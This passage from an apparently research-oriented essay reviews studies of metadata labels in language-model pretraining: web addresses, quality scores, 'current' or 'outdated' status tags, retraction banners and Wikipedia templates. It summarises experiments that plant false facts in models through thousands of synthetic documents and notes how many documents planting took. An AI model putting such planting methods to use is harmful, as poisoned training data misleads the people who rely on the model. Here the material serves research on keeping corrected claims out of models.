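Later studies found that the benefit depends on the type of label. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained similar models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb's educational subset. A model given full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model, which was trained without labels. Topic labels and quality scores rounded to whole numbers didn't speed up learning, and adding the quality score to the address lowered the final result to slightly below the ordinary model's. The gain from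 addresses appeared only when five worked examples preceded each test question. Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' method, which leaves out the addresses at the end of training, and found no gain in final scores.

The quality scores may have been too coarse. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used scores in steps of a tenth, which sped up learning about as much as addresses did. Using both together gave no lasting extra benefit. The rounded scores had only three levels in this dataset, as would a status label with the values "current", "corrected" and "withdrawn". This doesn't prove that a status label would fail, because these studies measured general test scores, not whether a model rejects a particular claim.

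Labels can also make a model worse at completing short, unlabelled prompts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages, with labels showing which grammar rules had produced each sentence. They then tested the models on the beginnings of sentences, without labels. Given five tokens, a model trained without labels completed 81% of sentences correctly, and one trained with full labels completed none. Given 25 tokens, both completed a little over 80%. The model trained with labels had relied on them to identify the rules, so it was worse at working out the rules from a few words.

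Developers already use such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training texts begin with their content type, language, subject area and source.

### What if the question has no label?

A formula in *Steerable by Design* (2026) helps explain what these labels do. Suppose the training text comes from several sources. A model that can't see the source has to guess it from the words so far, so its prediction is an average:

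P(next word | text) = sum over sources of P(next word | text, source) × P(source | text)

If a label gives the source, the second factor drops out and the model uses the prediction for that source alone.

The same reasoning applies to status labels. Suppose a builder labels the five wrong copies of the drug page "outdated" and the corrected page "current". After training, the model predicts 50 mg following the first label and 5 mg following the second. A user then asks for the dose without adding a label. The pages are otherwise almost identical, so the model has little to go on except that five of the six were outdated. Its prediction is

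(5/6) × 100% + (1/6) × 0% = 83% for 50 mg

The prediction is the same as it would have been without labels. If the software put "current" in front of the question, the prediction would be 5 mg.

This calculation is simplified, and the later training that turns a model into a chatbot might teach it to answer as if every question carried the label "current". But a result in *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fits it well. They had an AI judge rate each training document, partly for accuracy, and put a label from "low" to "high" in front of the text. A model with 7.5 billion weights trained this way from scratch averaged 48.7 on their tests, compared with 43.1 for an ordinary one. In a related experiment that continued training an existing model, the advantage almost disappeared when the test questions had no label.

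The judge rated accuracy from the text alone, so its ratings would not have reflected a paper's later retraction. A builder could use the same method with status labels from a retraction database, but would also have to add "current" to users' questions.

*MAPLE* (2026) offers similar evidence from location labels. Keeping geographic information in news text during training gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying it with the question. The study suggests that publication dates could similarly help a model tell apart answers from different periods, but it didn't test this.

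Gao and colleagues left labels out of the last part of training. If that part includes the outdated pages, the model trains on them without any warning that they are outdated. A builder who uses this method should remove those pages from the final stage.

### Why the results differ

The formula can't explain the two-stage experiment, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave no label with their questions and still found an effect. Several differences between their work and the warning experiments could matter, but researchers have tested only some.

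Slocum and colleagues tested the same warnings on all four classes, and only the egregious facts became weaker. They also found that a false statement was easier to plant when the original model assigned it a higher probability. A warning may therefore help mainly when the claim conflicts strongly with what the model has already learned. Most errors that need correcting are more plausible than that, because an editor would rarely miss a claim as absurd as an inverse cube law of gravity.

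Consistent use of the label matters too, at least in artificial data. The two-stage experiment varied how often a label was right, and Sutradhar and Roger varied how many tagged facts the model was trained on. Slocum and colleagues planted one fact at a time, so the warning appeared on thousands of documents about the same claim. Their model therefore could not learn from other subjects that the warning marks false claims. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the same warning on thousands of different false claims.

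A related possibility is that a label works only if it helps the model predict other text. The reliable label did this in the first stage, because the definitions it marked helped the model predict the answers. The warnings didn't help it predict any other documents. But in the two-stage experiment, a more consistent label was also more useful for prediction, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

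It is also unclear whether labels work better in pretraining than in finetuning, because the pretraining studies didn't plant labelled false claims and the warning experiments didn't include pretraining. A model trained from the start on millions of pages with a label might learn to use it better than a model that was shown the label only in finetuning, but this is a guess.

### Three labels in a real corpus

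A retraction banner is the label most like the warnings that Slocum and colleagues tested. It sits at the top of a document, and the finding below it is usually plausible, since the journal's reviewers accepted it. The test results suggest that the banner would do little to stop a model from learning the finding.

Planting a fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a single retracted paper in a real corpus may leave little trace, with or without a banner. Later papers that repeat the finding are a larger risk, and they rarely mention the retraction. In a real corpus, the word "RETRACTED" also appears on papers in every field, so a model has some chance to learn what it means. But it is an unreliable sign that a claim is false, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and many retracted papers enter a corpus with no notice.

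A builder could instead remove the paper and keep the journal's retraction notice, which names the paper. The model could then learn that the paper was retracted without training on its results. This seems safer than keeping both, though nobody appears to have compared the two approaches.

A Wikipedia template such as "better source needed" applies to one sentence in an article that may otherwise be sound. Editors also put it on many true statements with weak references, so it is a poor sign that a statement is false. If the builder adds web addresses to the training text, the address may even weaken the template's effect. A model that has learned to rely on Wikipedia pages could absorb the doubtful sentence along with the rest, as the model in the two-stage experiment absorbed false definitions from its reliable source. The experiments in this section labeled whole documents or separate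 definitions, so they don't show whether a model can apply a warning to one sentence and not the next.

If AI-written pages are wrong about as often as others, an "AI-generated" notice doesn't help the model predict which claims are true. In the two-stage experiment, a label that was right only half the time had no effect. The notice might still help the model separate styles of writing, as topic labels do. If AI-written pages about medicines turned out to be wrong more often than others, a model could learn to rely on them less.
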